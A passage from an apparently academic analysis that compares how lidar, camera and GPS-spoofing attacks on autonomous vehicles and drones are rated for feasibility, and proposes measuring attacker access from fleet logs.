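Academic classifications mostly leave out the access a covert attack depends on. *Navigating Threats* sorts lidar attacks into those that require physical proximity to the target vehicle or sensor and those that require placing something on the target object itself. All three scenarios with an object on a car fall into the second class, whether the car belongs to the attacker or a stranger and whether it is parked or waiting at a light. The classes distinguish attacks by what the attacker has to alter, but not by when they can reach it or for how long. Zhang and colleagues' review of sensor attacks explicitly leaves stealth out of its systematic analysis.

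Kühr and colleagues come closer to the industry's method. They rated 35 papers on camera attacks using the attack-potential approach, but made two major changes. They dropped elapsed time and replaced the window of opportunity with the distance between the attacker's system and the victim. An attack that works from 10 to 100 metres away scores 0, and one that requires a distance of less than 10 centimetres scores 10.

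They also gave 11 points to any attack that needs white-box knowledge, 5 to one that needs partial knowledge and 0 to a black-box attack. This treats how much an attacker must know as if it were how secret that information is. Physical attacks using printed images, stickers or 3D objects received risk values of only 1 to 3, partly because many of them require white-box knowledge. Three black-box attacks that used projectors or lasers received the maximum of 5.

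On this scale, the own-car attack would score 21: 6 for expertise, 11 for white-box knowledge, 4 for equipment and 0 for distance, since the panels work from more than 10 metres away. That score means low feasibility, whereas the rating in the earlier table was medium. Attaching the panels to a stranger's car would also score 21, whether the car is parked or stopped at a red light, because the distance between the panels and the AV is the same. Distance is a reasonable substitute for opportunity when someone aims a laser, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to attach an object to another person's car.

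In *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*, Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2024) measured how hard it is to attack the sensors of drones and small ground robots, instead of relying on judgement. The attacks included false satellite signals and sounds that disturb motion sensors. For each attack, they identified the conditions it needs and counted how often real vehicles met them. They call the result attack hardness.

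The team considered 12 attacks, with six types each at two levels of attacker capability. In a preliminary study, they failed to reproduce six of the 12. Using simulations, they found that the attacks needed an average of 4.4 kinds of prerequisite, many of which the original papers had not reported. Once the team met these conditions and tuned the attacks, 11 of the 12 succeeded.

In one failed attempt, the team transmitted false GPS signals to a drone, but its estimated position did not change because its receiver also used other satellite systems and its software cross-checked the position against motion sensors. The attack succeeded after the researchers fitted a GPS-only receiver and made the software rely on it more heavily. They then searched 30,059 of users' flight and driving logs and found that both conditions held in 18,271 of them, or 61%. Across all the attacks, an average of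 57% of real-world configurations were vulnerable.

These percentages do not apply to attached objects because the attacks were remote, and the conditions concerned the vehicle's type, hardware, software, settings and environment, not whether an attacker could get close enough to touch it. A vulnerable configuration also does not guarantee a successful attack, since someone still has to carry it out.

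The method would still suit the access problem well. An operator could use its fleet's logs to measure how often an AV stands unoccupied for at least a given time, how often someone comes within reach of its sensors, and how soon afterwards staff inspect it. Its AVs could also record how long they spend behind stationary cars and which sensors detect those cars at braking distance. The operator could then base the window-of-opportunity score for its own vehicles on these measurements. It could also estimate how often an AV would encounter an altered car, a frequency that ISO/SAE 21434's feasibility score leaves out.
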